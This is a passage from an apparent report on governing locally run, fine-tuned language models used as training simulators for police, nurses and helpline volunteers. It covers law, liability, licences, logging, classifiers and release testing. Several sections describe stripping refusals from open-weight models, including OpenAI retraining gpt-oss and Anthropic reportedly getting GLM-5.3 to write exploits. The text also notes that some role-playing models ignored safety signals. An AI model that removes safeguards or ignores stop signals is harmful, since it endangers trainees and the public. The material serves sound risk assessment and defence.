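The AI Act does not cover some of these projects. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built and used solely for scientific research. A navy's simulated enemy commander would usually qualify for the first exclusion and a university's simulated forum for the second, but ordinary police training qualifies for neither.

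### Why California and New York don't reach small models

California's law on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The small models in this field are all far below that threshold. Qwen 2.5 3B took about 1/300 of that computation, even with its original training included. By the same formula, a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 31 times as many as Qwen 2.5 had.

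New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train a model. A fine-tuner therefore wouldn't become one just by downloading a model that another company had trained with 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise explains that companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the Act exempts academic research at the state's universities.

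An earlier version of the New York law could have applied to some small models because it covered models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a frontier model's answers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed that clause. An operator that trained a small simulator on a frontier model's conversations would now be outside the Act, though it might still breach the frontier model provider's terms.

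These laws also concern much larger harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as targeting catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A recruit's breakdown or the leak of a model that plays an extremist recruiter would rarely meet that definition.

Other states may choose different rules, and Congress may override them. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One bipartisan federal draft would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate bill would override state AI laws but create a duty of care for AI firms (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An operator should watch the Senate bill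 more closely, because a duty of care need not depend on a computing threshold.

### Content that a training purpose does not excuse

Most threats, insults and talk of suicide are lawful in a training exercise. Sexual material involving children is the clearest exception. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans the use of any AI system, whether local or hosted, to generate child sexual abuse material. The European Union allows exceptions for authorities with a legal power to produce such material, for instance to investigate crime, and for some safety testing. A private training company can't assume it has that power.

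The EU ban's definition centers on images and live performances, so a text-only simulation of a child witness would normally fall outside it. National law can go further, as in Canada, where the criminal code also covers some written material. A police force that simulates interviews about abuse, as the Swiss team did, should get a prosecutor's advice on what the child may describe before it generates any transcripts, particularly if it plans to add a voice or an avatar.

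The AI Act's other new ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without their consent. Scenarios about stalking or sexual blackmail should therefore use invented people. Suppliers of systems that can produce such material must also take reasonable precautions if this misuse is foreseeable, and the European Union lists refusal training among the possible safeguards. A company that removed the refusals from an image or voice model and sold it as a simulator would need another safeguard against this misuse.

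In the UK, it is a crime to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but it is a defence to have a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. A researcher charged with saving an uncensored model's bomb-making instructions would have to produce enough evidence to raise that defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. It is safer to write the scenario so that nobody needs working instructions, since a youth worker can practise talking to an extremist without them.

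### Who pays if someone is hurt

An operator that no AI-specific rule covers can still lose a lawsuit. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, and the New York State Senate text preserves people's existing rights and remedies.

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A recruit might sue because the simulated driver kept shouting after the recruit gave the stop signal. A motorist might claim that an officer used force because simulator training had led the officer to expect a fight at every stop. The motorist's case would be much harder to prove, because the officer's other training and experience could also have influenced that decision.

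US courts sometimes think about reasonable care in terms of a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that testing the stop signal properly costs $2,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected loss is $5,000, so skipping the test would be negligent. Courts rarely have numbers this neat, but the reasoning explains why cheap precautions matter so much. An operator that removed a model's refusals and never tested the result would have trouble defending that choice, because the published side effects make some of the harm foreseeable.

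Some victims cannot bring such a claim. Recruits who are employees may have to use a workers' compensation scheme instead, and some US public bodies are immune from it.

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer.

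The one-third rule gives no protection here, because a fine-tuned model could be far below that threshold and still count as substantially modified if the training created a new danger. A company that sold such a simulator to fifty academies could therefore be liable as its manufacturer. A volunteer who gives away an uncensored model outside any business would probably be exempt, so a company that built that model into its product would have nobody to pass the claim to. The directive concerns commercial activity, so it may not cover an academy that builds a simulator only for its own recruits, but negligence law would still apply.

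US law on whether a chatbot is a product is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot had played fictional characters with him. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the app's design proceed, including one against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether the product was defective. The ruling is only one trial judge's early decision, but a clinical simulator company would find it hard to ignore because the case involved a role-playing model and a suicide.

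### Licences on a private machine

A downloaded model comes with its developer's terms. Three small models from the earlier experiments show how much these can differ.

| Model and terms | Who may use it | Sensitive uses | Removing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen Research License | Anyone, for research or evaluation; commercial use needs Alibaba's permission | No list of banned subjects | No specific ban |
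| Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's community licence and acceptable use policy | Almost anyone, including businesses | Bans on military use and on promoting violence or self-harm | Ban on intentionally removing safety measures |
| gpt-oss-20b, Apache 2.0 licence | Anyone, for any purpose | None in the licence; a short OpenAI usage policy requires users to obey the law | No specific ban |

The fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B is the most realistic police model, but its licence is the most awkward for a police academy because it covers only research and evaluation, not routine training. An academy that wanted to use the model every week should ask Alibaba for permission or start from another model, such as one of the several other sizes of Qwen 2.5 released under Apache 2.0.

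The training data has its own terms of use. Hasan and colleagues released their transcripts under a non-commercial research licence. They restrict models trained on the transcripts to controlled educational simulation and rule out surveillance, predictive policing and profiling. A company therefore could not simply train a commercial simulator on the transcripts, even if its base model had no restrictions.

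Meta's terms allow simulated patients more clearly than simulated enemies. Portraying a suicidal person so that nurses can practise does not promote suicide, but a war game looks like a military use. Meta has, however, made exceptions for US defence agencies and their contractors. An operator that downloads someone else's uncensored version of Llama 3.2 is still subject to Meta's terms, and the alteration may have breached them.

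Only the developer can normally enforce these terms, and it can't see what happens on a private machine. It might learn of a breach from a research paper, a tender document, a former employee or evidence in a lawsuit. Alibaba and Meta can then end the licence and require the operator to delete the model, but they may have to go to court to enforce this, which under the Qwen licence means a court in Hangzhou. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, so a developer may have to rely on contract law.

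A patient or motorist harmed by the model usually has no right to enforce the licence, but their lawyer could cite the operator's breach of it as evidence of carelessness. The three licences also disclaim warranties, which leaves the operator little chance of recovering its costs from the developer. Terms like these influence organisations that publish their work, face audits or fear lawsuits, but they do very little to stop someone who has taken a copy of the model home.

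### Research that no ethics board reviews

Many simulation studies never go before a university ethics board, which could question the use of an uncensored model. US rules on federally funded research protect human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A forum of simulated users has no human subjects. Studies of public material can also be exempt, and Hasan and colleagues place their police videos under the exemption for observing public behaviour.

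A study with real trainees, such as the nurses in Montpellier, would normally need review, but the board's main concern is the participants. Under US rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research among its risks. A board could therefore examine whether a simulated patient might distress the nurses without considering what would happen if an uncensored version of the model leaked. The AI Act's research exclusion may also cover the study, so in some cases nobody outside the research team examines the choice of model.

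The best argument for extending review is that people outside the study would bear much of the harm. If a model built to simulate an extremist recruiter leaked, the young people it was used to target would not have consented to that risk. Review is most useful before training begins, when the team can still change its plans. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review similarly requires researchers to address their project's risks to society before they receive certain grants. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who set it up, reported in 2021 that more than half of the researchers they surveyed thought it had influenced their project's design.

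Opponents can reply that most of these projects add little risk, since thousands of uncensored models are already public. Ethics boards seldom include anyone who can judge a model's side effects, and a slow or badly informed review could delay harmless studies without making dangerous ones safer. Researchers might also avoid review by describing their model vaguely. Much of the practice also isn't research, so a police academy that trains recruits or a company that sells simulators would face no ethics board even if universities extended their rules.

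These objections make a convincing case against a full review of every simulation, but a much weaker one against a short check of the few projects that could do serious harm. A university could require this check when a team plans to remove refusals or use an uncensored model, train on private conversations with offenders, or release a model whose messages could manipulate a real person. Someone with technical knowledge would ask why an ordinary model won't do, who will have access and what the team will publish. The simulated hostile driver trained on public videos would need no check if its base model kept its refusals, but the simulated extremist recruiter would need one before anyone opened the seized chats. A police force or company could put the same questions to someone outside the project team without waiting for universities to change their rules.

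## Running a local model under control

Once an operator runs its own model, it alone must decide who may use it, what it may say and when to switch it off. It has to make these decisions roughly in the order a project reaches them, from writing down the purpose to deleting the last copy. For a police academy in England or Wales, the closest guidance is *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) from the College of Policing, the professional body for police there. The guidance adds no new obligations. Its pages on governance, testing and monitoring don't mention training simulators, so an academy has to adapt them.

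### Purpose, approval and base model

The written purpose should name the trainees, the skill and the simulated person. "Recruits will practise ordering a hostile driver out of a car" is narrow enough to test. A broad purpose such as "scenario training" saves paperwork when instructors want a new character, but it would also let them simulate a real suspect without further approval. If the session records include characters or users that the approval didn't mention, the project has gone beyond its written purpose.

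The academy then has to choose who reviews the project. Its own project board could do it quickly, but the board's members want the project to go ahead. The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) recommends an independently chaired ethics committee for projects with a high risk of harm to people's rights, and a forum separate from the project board for other projects. The simulated driver would suit the forum, but the simulated extremist recruiter would need the committee. Both bodies only advise, and the chief constable decides. The College therefore asks forces to record the advice and what difference it made, along with the tools they considered and any trade-offs. If these records show that a reviewer has never asked for a change, that reviewer probably isn't providing much scrutiny.

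These rules may also apply to a model that an academy makes itself. Surrey Police's *Artificial intelligence policy*, for example, covers AI that the force designs or develops as well as AI that it buys.

The sensible default for the base model is an ordinary open-weight model that keeps its refusals and whose licence allows routine training. An uncensored model is worth considering only if ordinary ones fail on the academy's own scenes, and using one makes the before-and-after tests more important. A poor choice may lead to refusals in class, or it may go unnoticed until someone asks the model for help with a crime, so the tests need to include requests from outside the role.

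### What anonymised transcripts still reveal

Training data can come from real encounters, from actors or from another language model. Real encounters contain the interruptions and half-finished sentences that make a simulated driver convincing, but the people in them never agreed to take part. Actors can give consent, although they cost more and may overact. Synthetic conversations expose nobody, but they can carry over the politeness of the model that generated them.

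Hasan and colleagues had no contact with the people in their police videos. They checked the anonymisation by hand, released only text, and kept the raw material on password-protected systems. But one transcript printed in their paper contains what looks like a deputy's surname, and another gives the date and time, to the minute, of a call about a teenager's car. The paper also lists the channels that supplied the videos, so a determined reader might find the originals. An operator should test the anonymisation by having someone who did not prepare the data try to identify the people in a sample of transcripts.

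*Beyond Prompt* (2026) simulated patients with cognitive impairments. It derived the adjustments that make a model sound impaired entirely from conversations that language models had written, and used public, de-identified medical samples only for brief profiles, such as a patient's age and complaint. A clinic could divide its data the same way, since it often needs realistic symptoms more than real patients' words.

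A fine-tuned model can also repeat parts of its training data. The operator can test for this by giving the model the opening words of distinctive lines from the transcripts and checking whether it completes them. If it does, deleting the transcripts will not remove the private details from the model, and the operator will have to retrain it without them.

### Who can copy the model, and who can read the logs

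Recruits need to talk to the driver, but not to change its instructions or open its files. A locked interface that offers only approved scenarios prevents most casual misuse. Instructors may want to edit the instructions during a lesson. Doing so would make teaching more flexible, but it would also turn the simulator into a general chatbot. The academy can let them choose from prepared variations instead.

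The College of Policing's *Getting started* (2025) warns about "overprivileged access", where staff can reach sensitive data they don't need for their work, and asks forces to finish vetting outside parties before testing begins. The same precautions should apply to the model's files. One server in a locked room is easier to protect than twenty headsets, but headsets can be used in other places, such as a car park. An academy that needs portability should encrypt each device and count them after every session. Warning signs include an unexplained copy, an account that still works after its owner has left, and a simulator that answers requests from the internet.

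Logging is harder because it can undo the privacy that led the operator to run the model locally. A clinic that keeps every conversation creates a record of its staff's mistakes, and perhaps of things they disclosed while upset. If it keeps nothing, it can't investigate a complaint or notice that someone used the model at an unusual hour.

| What the operator keeps | What an investigator could find out | Main drawback |
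|---|---|---|
| Session events: user, time, scenario, model version, warnings and stops | Who used the model and when, but not what it said | Cannot settle a dispute about a reply |
| Full transcripts | Everything said in the session | Exposes trainees to managers, hackers and legal demands |
| Session events, plus encrypted transcripts that two people must open together | Everything, until the operator deletes the transcripts | Takes more work, and someone must guard the keys |

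For most training, the third option is the best compromise. Thirty days would usually give a trainee enough time to complain, and the operator could then delete any transcript that isn't part of an investigation. Neither keyholder should be the trainee's line manager, and trainees should know the rules before they start. Where the law requires records to be kept for longer, keeping the session events is often enough.

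The logs should go to a machine that project staff cannot edit. To find missing entries, the operator can compare the logged sessions with the hours when the graphics card was busy. This won't detect someone using a stolen copy on another computer, so the operator also needs to record who copies the model's files.

### A simulated child whose choices follow rules

An operator can limit what a simulated person does before any filter checks the reply. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a simulated child built this way to train volunteers at children's helplines, such as De Kindertelefoon in the Netherlands. New counsellors there usually practise with a colleague who plays the child, which takes up the colleague's time. The simulated child is bullied at school, and written rules control what the child believes and wants. Meta's language model Llama 3.2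 interprets the trainee's messages and writes the child's replies.

A typical exchange works as follows:

1. The trainee types "How does that make you feel?"
2. The software searches more than 2,000 labelled messages for the most similar ones and gives them to the language model. The model picks the matching intent, in this case a question about feelings, or returns "unknown".
3. The rules update the child's beliefs. This question strengthens the belief that the trainee is trustworthy.
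4. The rules use those beliefs to set the child's current goal and select a response, for which people have written four versions.
5. The language model writes a new reply with a similar tone and structure to those four.

The trainee is supposed to follow a five-phase method: build rapport, clarify the story, set a goal, work towards it and wrap up. If the trainee skips a phase, the child may leave the chat. Rules determine whether this happens, not the language model, so the child may leave even if the conversation was pleasant.

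Control is weakest in what Al Owayyed and colleagues call the bypass, where the language model finds no matching intent and writes a reply without examples to follow. This lets the child respond sensibly to a surprising question, but it also gives the model the most freedom in situations its designers did not foresee. The older, fully rule-based version answers such questions with a stock line about the child's current goal, which is safer but often sounds odd. An operator could use stock lines for sensitive subjects and allow the bypass elsewhere. The operator should also track how often the bypass runs, because rising use means the rules no longer cover what trainees say.

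In a first evaluation, four people checked the parts separately. The language model recognised all 14 intents in 12 test messages, compared with 12 for the rule-based system and a median of 13 for the human raters. On a seven-point scale, the raters gave the language model's replies an average of 6.30 and human-written replies 6.28. This evidence is modest because the raters were a medical student and three people from computer science, they often disagreed about the replies, and most scores were near the top of the scale. The average also combines bypass replies with the others, so it doesn't show how the bypass performed alone.

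In the second evaluation, 37 online participants spent 15 minutes with each version, in random order. They rated both from −3 to 3.

| Measure | Rules only | Rules and language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Twenty-six of the 37 participants preferred the version with the language model. The differences in human-like behaviour and attitude were fairly clear, but those in naturalness and engagement could have been due to chance. The participants had degrees but were not helpline volunteers, and Al Owayyed and colleagues did not measure what they learned or whether the child ever said anything harmful. The trial supports adding a language model to a scripted character, but it did not include a language model without the rules, so an operator can't use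 the results to judge how much the rules reduce realism.

The design would transfer well to the traffic stop, and Al Owayyed and colleagues suggest using it to practise calming an aggressive person. The driver's belief that the officer will listen could rise when the recruit explains the reason for the stop, and the rules could let the driver get out once that belief is high enough. The language model would only generate the driver's swearing. The system would need to respond faster, because the helpline trainer took 15 to 25 seconds to reply.

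### Classifiers that check the operator's own rules

Most safety classifiers look for fixed categories such as violence, and would constantly flag a hostile driver. A policy-tuned classifier instead applies the operator's own written rules. For the traffic stop, the rules might allow insults and threats against the officer but forbid sexual remarks, names of real people and usable instructions for making weapons.

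In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared such classifiers on two tests. DynaBench contains 543 conversations, about half of which break a rule. AdaptiveSafety, which the team built, contains 1,000 records, mostly of AI agents using software. The rates below are calculated from the precision and recall the team measured.

| Classifier | DynaBench: violations missed | DynaBench: permitted cases flagged | AdaptiveSafety: violations missed | AdaptiveSafety: permitted cases flagged |
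|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B (local) | 31% | 9% | 27% | 45% |
| AdaGuard 8B (local) | 25% | 21% | 18% | 3% |
| AdaGuard 0.6B (local) | 24% | 73% | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (local) | 98% | 0% | 74% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 (hosted) | 25% | 9% | 6% | 42% |

Qwen3Guard received the rules but still classified by its own fixed categories, which probably explains why it missed so much. AdaGuard 8B did best on its developers' own test and less well on the other. DynaGuard 8B was the most accurate local classifier on DynaBench but flagged nearly half of the permitted cases on AdaptiveSafety. Neither test involves simulated people, so operators can't pick a classifier from this table without testing it on their own scenes.

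False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If a share π of replies break the rules, and the classifier catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the chance that a flagged reply really breaks a rule is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one reply in 100 breaks a rule and DynaGuard 8B's DynaBench rates apply to single replies. Out of 1,000 replies, DynaGuard would catch 7 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag about 90 permitted replies, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. A driver who speaks 30 times in a session would set off nearly three false alarms on average, so the exercise would be unworkable if it stopped automatically at every alarm.

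A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still flag many safe examples. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a classifier that was right in 91.78% of cases overall but flagged 54.31% of the safe examples in its content-safety tests. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) tells forces to weigh false positives against missed cases, rather than use accuracy, to evaluate classification tools.

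The way an operator writes its rules also affects the error rate. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could name every rule that a conversation broke. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b got the whole list right in 36.8% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.3% when the rules had exceptions and conditions. Checking one rule at a time, with the related exceptions attached, raised the latter figure to 28.4%, but took a separate check for each of about 29 rules. Naming every broken rule is a much stricter test than noticing that something is wrong. Still, a simulator's policy should be short, and each rule should make sense without the others.

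Zhang and colleagues also found that models often treated quoted or negated words as if the speaker meant them. A driver's line such as "I'm not going to hit you" could therefore trigger a rule against threats of assault. Operators should include such lines when they test a classifier.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, in the company's own tests, the smaller model classified a text correctly under all the policies at once in 43.6% of cases, and the larger one in 46.3%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, but few academies will have that many. The company also warns that the models can be slow and that their written reasoning can contain invented content, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to explain why a reply failed.

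A fast conversation needs two checks. A small classifier or word list can block the worst replies before the trainee hears them, and a slower classifier can review the transcript afterwards. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement internally. *Beyond Prompt* also used two methods, a keyword filter for its human participants and a language model that caught every harmful output in a test of more severely impaired patients. An operator would also need to know the false alarm rate, because a filter can catch every harmful output by blocking harmless ones too.

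Clinical classifiers have similar limits. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) counted 82 false positives and 43 false negatives when its filter sorted 898 examples into types of mental health crisis. In a simulation, such a filter should screen only the trainee's messages. It will still make mistakes when a nurse correctly asks about suicide, so a person should check its alerts.

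The operator can test whether the checks still work by planting known violations among ordinary replies every month. A sudden drop in alarms might mean either that the driver has improved or that the classifier has stopped running.

### Trainees, instructors and people in the recordings

Trainees should know before a session what subjects it covers, and should be able to decline without giving their manager a reason. Making the exercise optional protects people with relevant trauma, but a police officer can't avoid every violent driver at work. The academy can offer recruits with such trauma a milder version or a human role-player first. In *SimAI* (2026), mental health professionals' ratings of simulated patients varied with the professionals' experience, which suggests that beginners and experts may also need different simulated patients.

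The instructor needs a stop control that does not depend on the model. A spoken safe word works only if the model recognises and obeys it, and some role-playing models carried on despite players' safety signals. The instructor and the trainee should each have a physical button that immediately cuts the sound and picture and discards any reply still waiting to play. Operators should test the buttons in the middle of a shouted sentence, with several replies queued. After a stop, the instructor should speak to the trainee out of character, check how the trainee is, and decide whether to continue.

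If nobody ever presses the button, the sessions may be comfortable, or trainees may be afraid of looking weak. A short private questionnaire would help show which. A supervisor should also check instructors' exposure, because an instructor may hear the same material many times in a week when each recruit hears it only once.

The people in the training recordings have no built-in way to opt out. An academy that uses its own body-camera footage could ask their permission, which respects their wishes but may distress someone who wants to forget the encounter. If it can't ask, it should at least exclude children and people in a mental health crisis, and publish a way to object. It should also record which transcripts it used to train each version of the model, so that it can retrain without a person's transcripts if they object.

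### Incidents and deletion

Before the first session, the operator has to decide what counts as an incident. The list needs to be short enough that people read the resulting reports, but long enough to catch early warnings. It might include a failed stop, a missing copy, use outside the approved purpose, a reply that names a real person, and a trainee needing support afterwards. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) recommends thresholds that trigger human review, retesting and a return to the ethics body. It also asks forces for contingency plans and a route for complaints from inside and outside the organisation.

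Reports could go to the project lead, who understands the system, or to someone outside the project, who has less reason to play them down. Sending them to both takes little extra effort. The operator can then compare the reports with the session events. Ten emergency stops and no reports would mean that the reporting system isn't working.

When the project ends, the operator can delete everything or keep a sealed copy. Researchers may need a copy to repeat a study, and an academy may need one to answer a lawsuit, but every copy can leak. An encrypted copy with a fixed deletion date serves both needs. In the College of Policing's *Suggested roles and responsibilities* (2025), the project lead oversees the safe closure of a discontinued tool. *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from the British security research centre CENTRIC, also covers decommissioning.

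Deletion usually fails because someone forgets a copy on a headset, in a backup or on a contractor's laptop. The National Law Review lists updated asset inventories among the practical steps that follow from a draft cybersecurity profile by NIST, the US standards agency. An operator that records each copy in such an inventory when making it can check off every deletion at the end.

### Where official guidance runs out

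NIST is also preparing security guidance for organisations that adapt and use language models, in the form of overlays that tailor its existing catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST had issued a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI by October 2026, but no overlay for language models. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume on generative AI third in the planned series.

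NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that existing controls already provide a common foundation for AI systems, so an academy can apply its usual rules for accounts, backups and logs to the model's files now. But the COSAiS overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a simulator could meet all three aims while still shouting at a recruit who had asked it to stop.

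The College of Policing advises forces to check that generative tools don't produce hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content. That check makes sense for a chatbot that talks to the public, but a simulated hostile driver or suicidal patient would fail it by playing the role correctly. The academy should replace the check with a written list of what each character may and may not say, and ask the scrutiny forum to approve the list. The academy also has to write a rule for ending an exercise when a trainee is distressed, because the College's monitoring advice doesn't include one.

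Other parts of the guidance apply directly to simulators. The College of Policing recommends attacking the system to find its weaknesses, comparing its output with a person's on the same task, and locking the model before any test in real use. Locking a simulator's model means doing no further training between the final tests and the first class.

### An approval record for a traffic-stop simulator

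The record below is an illustration. The academy, the people and all the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recruits practise ordering a hostile driver out of a car and calming the driver. The approval covers no other character. |
| Alternatives tried | Two hosted models, 90 conversations each: refusals spoiled 1 and 3, and slow replies spoiled 38 and 44. The untuned local model: stiff or meek replies spoiled 52 of 90. Role-play with colleagues works but takes two instructors per recruit. |
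| Reason for going local | Response time. Refusals were a minor problem. |
| Model and data | Qwen 2.5 7B under an Apache 2.0 licence, with refusals left in place. The academy fine-tuned it on 600 role-plays by instructors and paid actors, all with written consent. |
| Realism test | Worst of three training runs: 4 of 90 conversations spoiled. Limit: 5. |
| Harmful requests outside the role | Worst run: 11 of 400 fulfilled, the same as the original model. Limit: no increase. |
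| Stop button | Worked within one second in 300 of 300 trials, so the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Limit: no failures. |
| Classifier | Missed 5 of 100 planted violations and flagged 16 of 400 permitted replies. Limits: 10 and 20. |
| Not yet known | Whether recruits handle real drivers better afterwards. |
| Owner | Inspector Helen Marsh, head of simulation training |
| Approval | The chief constable and the head of information security, 1 December 2026. The scrutiny forum asked for a second instructor during the first month, and the academy agreed. |
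| Limits | One training room, no network connection, an instructor always present. No automatic marking, no real suspects and no copies outside the academy. |
| Records | Session events for 12 months; encrypted transcripts for 30 days. |
| Suspend immediately if | The stop button fails, a copy goes missing, or the driver names a real person. |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the purpose, model, training data or compression changes. Without renewal, Inspector Marsh deletes every copy on the inventory. |

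If instructors wanted the same model to play a violent partner in March, this record would not cover that use. Inspector Marsh would have to write a new purpose, test new scenes and return to the forum. Before renewing in May, she would also have to time the current hosted models again, because a faster hosted model would remove the academy's main reason for running its own.

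## What base-model developers and hosting platforms can do

A base-model developer can influence every copy of a model until it publishes the weights, while an operator can protect only its own copy. A hosting platform can remove a file later, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. The measures that affect the most copies are therefore those taken before release, though most of them have drawbacks for legitimate operators.

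### Testing the worst version before release

Developers of open-weight models have often judged the danger of a release by how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, but it scored higher than human experts after the researchers retrained it.

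The OpenAI researchers asked how capable a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open-weight models, in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They made the most capable versions they could, kept them private and compared them with models people could already use.

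| Compared with | Why it matters | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model, with its refusals off | OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level | Weaker overall on OpenAI's tests; about equal on outside biology tests |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open-weight | Attackers could already download them | At most slightly ahead on most biology tests |
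| Human experts, where OpenAI had their scores | They show what expert-level help looks like | Ahead on some written questions, behind at correcting laboratory protocols |

In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

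OpenAI was judging its own product, but the study probably overstated how much worse gpt-oss was than rival open models, because the researchers did not retrain the rivals or give them the same tools. For anyone building simulations, a more serious limit is that the study covered only biology and cyberattacks. It did not test whether a retrained model would be better at fraud, grooming or extremist recruitment, the crimes a leaked simulator is most likely to help with.

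Comparing each new model only with the best existing one also allows small gains to add up. On the outside biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. If ten developers in turn each released a model 4 points better than the last, each gain would look small, but the total would be 40 points. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison, and OpenAI used both.

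Developers have not made this kind of test standard for later releases, and systematic comparisons with existing tools are still rare. A competitor, Anthropic, did some of this testing for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Stokel-Walker reports in the AI newsletter Transformer (November 2026) that Anthropic got the model to write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. The weights were already public by then, so the findings could warn people but came too late to affect the decision to release.

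Testing is a burden for developers, but it does little more than delay operators, since a simulated driver doesn't need the newest model. A university group that trains a small model can't spend a million dollars attacking it, and probably has no reason to, so it makes sense to expect the full test only for the most capable open-weight models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

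Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned, but further training can undo this. Developers can also filter the data before training, using classifiers to remove documents about, for example, making biological weapons, so that the model never learns the details.

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without making them worse at unrelated tasks, and it took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The team then tried to restore this knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, about 24 times as much as the police trainer's fine-tuning used. The models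 remained substantially resistant, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few dozen training steps.

OpenAI tried a milder measure with less success, roughly halving several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from. A developer that advertises filtered data should therefore say how much it removed and test the model on the filtered topics.

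O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. This gap matters less for a simulator with no network connection. It can even help legitimate users, because a team training for chemical spills could supply its own vetted reference sheets to a filtered model. Biologists who need broad knowledge of pathogens would lose more from filtering and would probably need another model.

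For most simulations, it makes a great difference whether a developer removes weapons knowledge or trains the model to refuse anything violent.

| What happens in the exercise | Model without weapons knowledge | Model that refuses to depict violence |
|---|---|---|
| The driver threatens to hit the officer | Plays the scene normally | Refuses, or makes the driver meek |
| A patient hints at a plan for suicide | Plays the scene normally | May refuse, if its rules treat self-harm as violence |
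| Someone asks for instructions for a biological weapon | Lacks the details, even if it tries to answer | Refuses until someone removes the refusals |
| A recruiter flatters a lonely teenager | Plays the scene normally | May also play it, since nothing in the words is violent |

Developers could filter out the most dangerous knowledge and still allow fictional threats. A model can play a furious driver, with insults, threats and a reason to be late for work, without knowing about weapons. A blanket refusal of violence spoils that exercise, and it protects nobody once someone has removed the refusals. If ordinary models allowed fictional threats, operators would have less reason to download an uncensored one, though nobody has measured how many would stay with an ordinary model.

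Neither approach deals with the recruiter. Flattery, patience and sympathy are common in ordinary conversation and fiction, so a filter could not remove them without ruining the model for everything else. For crimes that rely on conversation, controlling the specialised training data remains more useful than anything the base-model developer can do.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Some researchers try to make refusals, or gaps in knowledge, last through later training. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original parameters so that the attack achieves less. In simplified form, the training reduces

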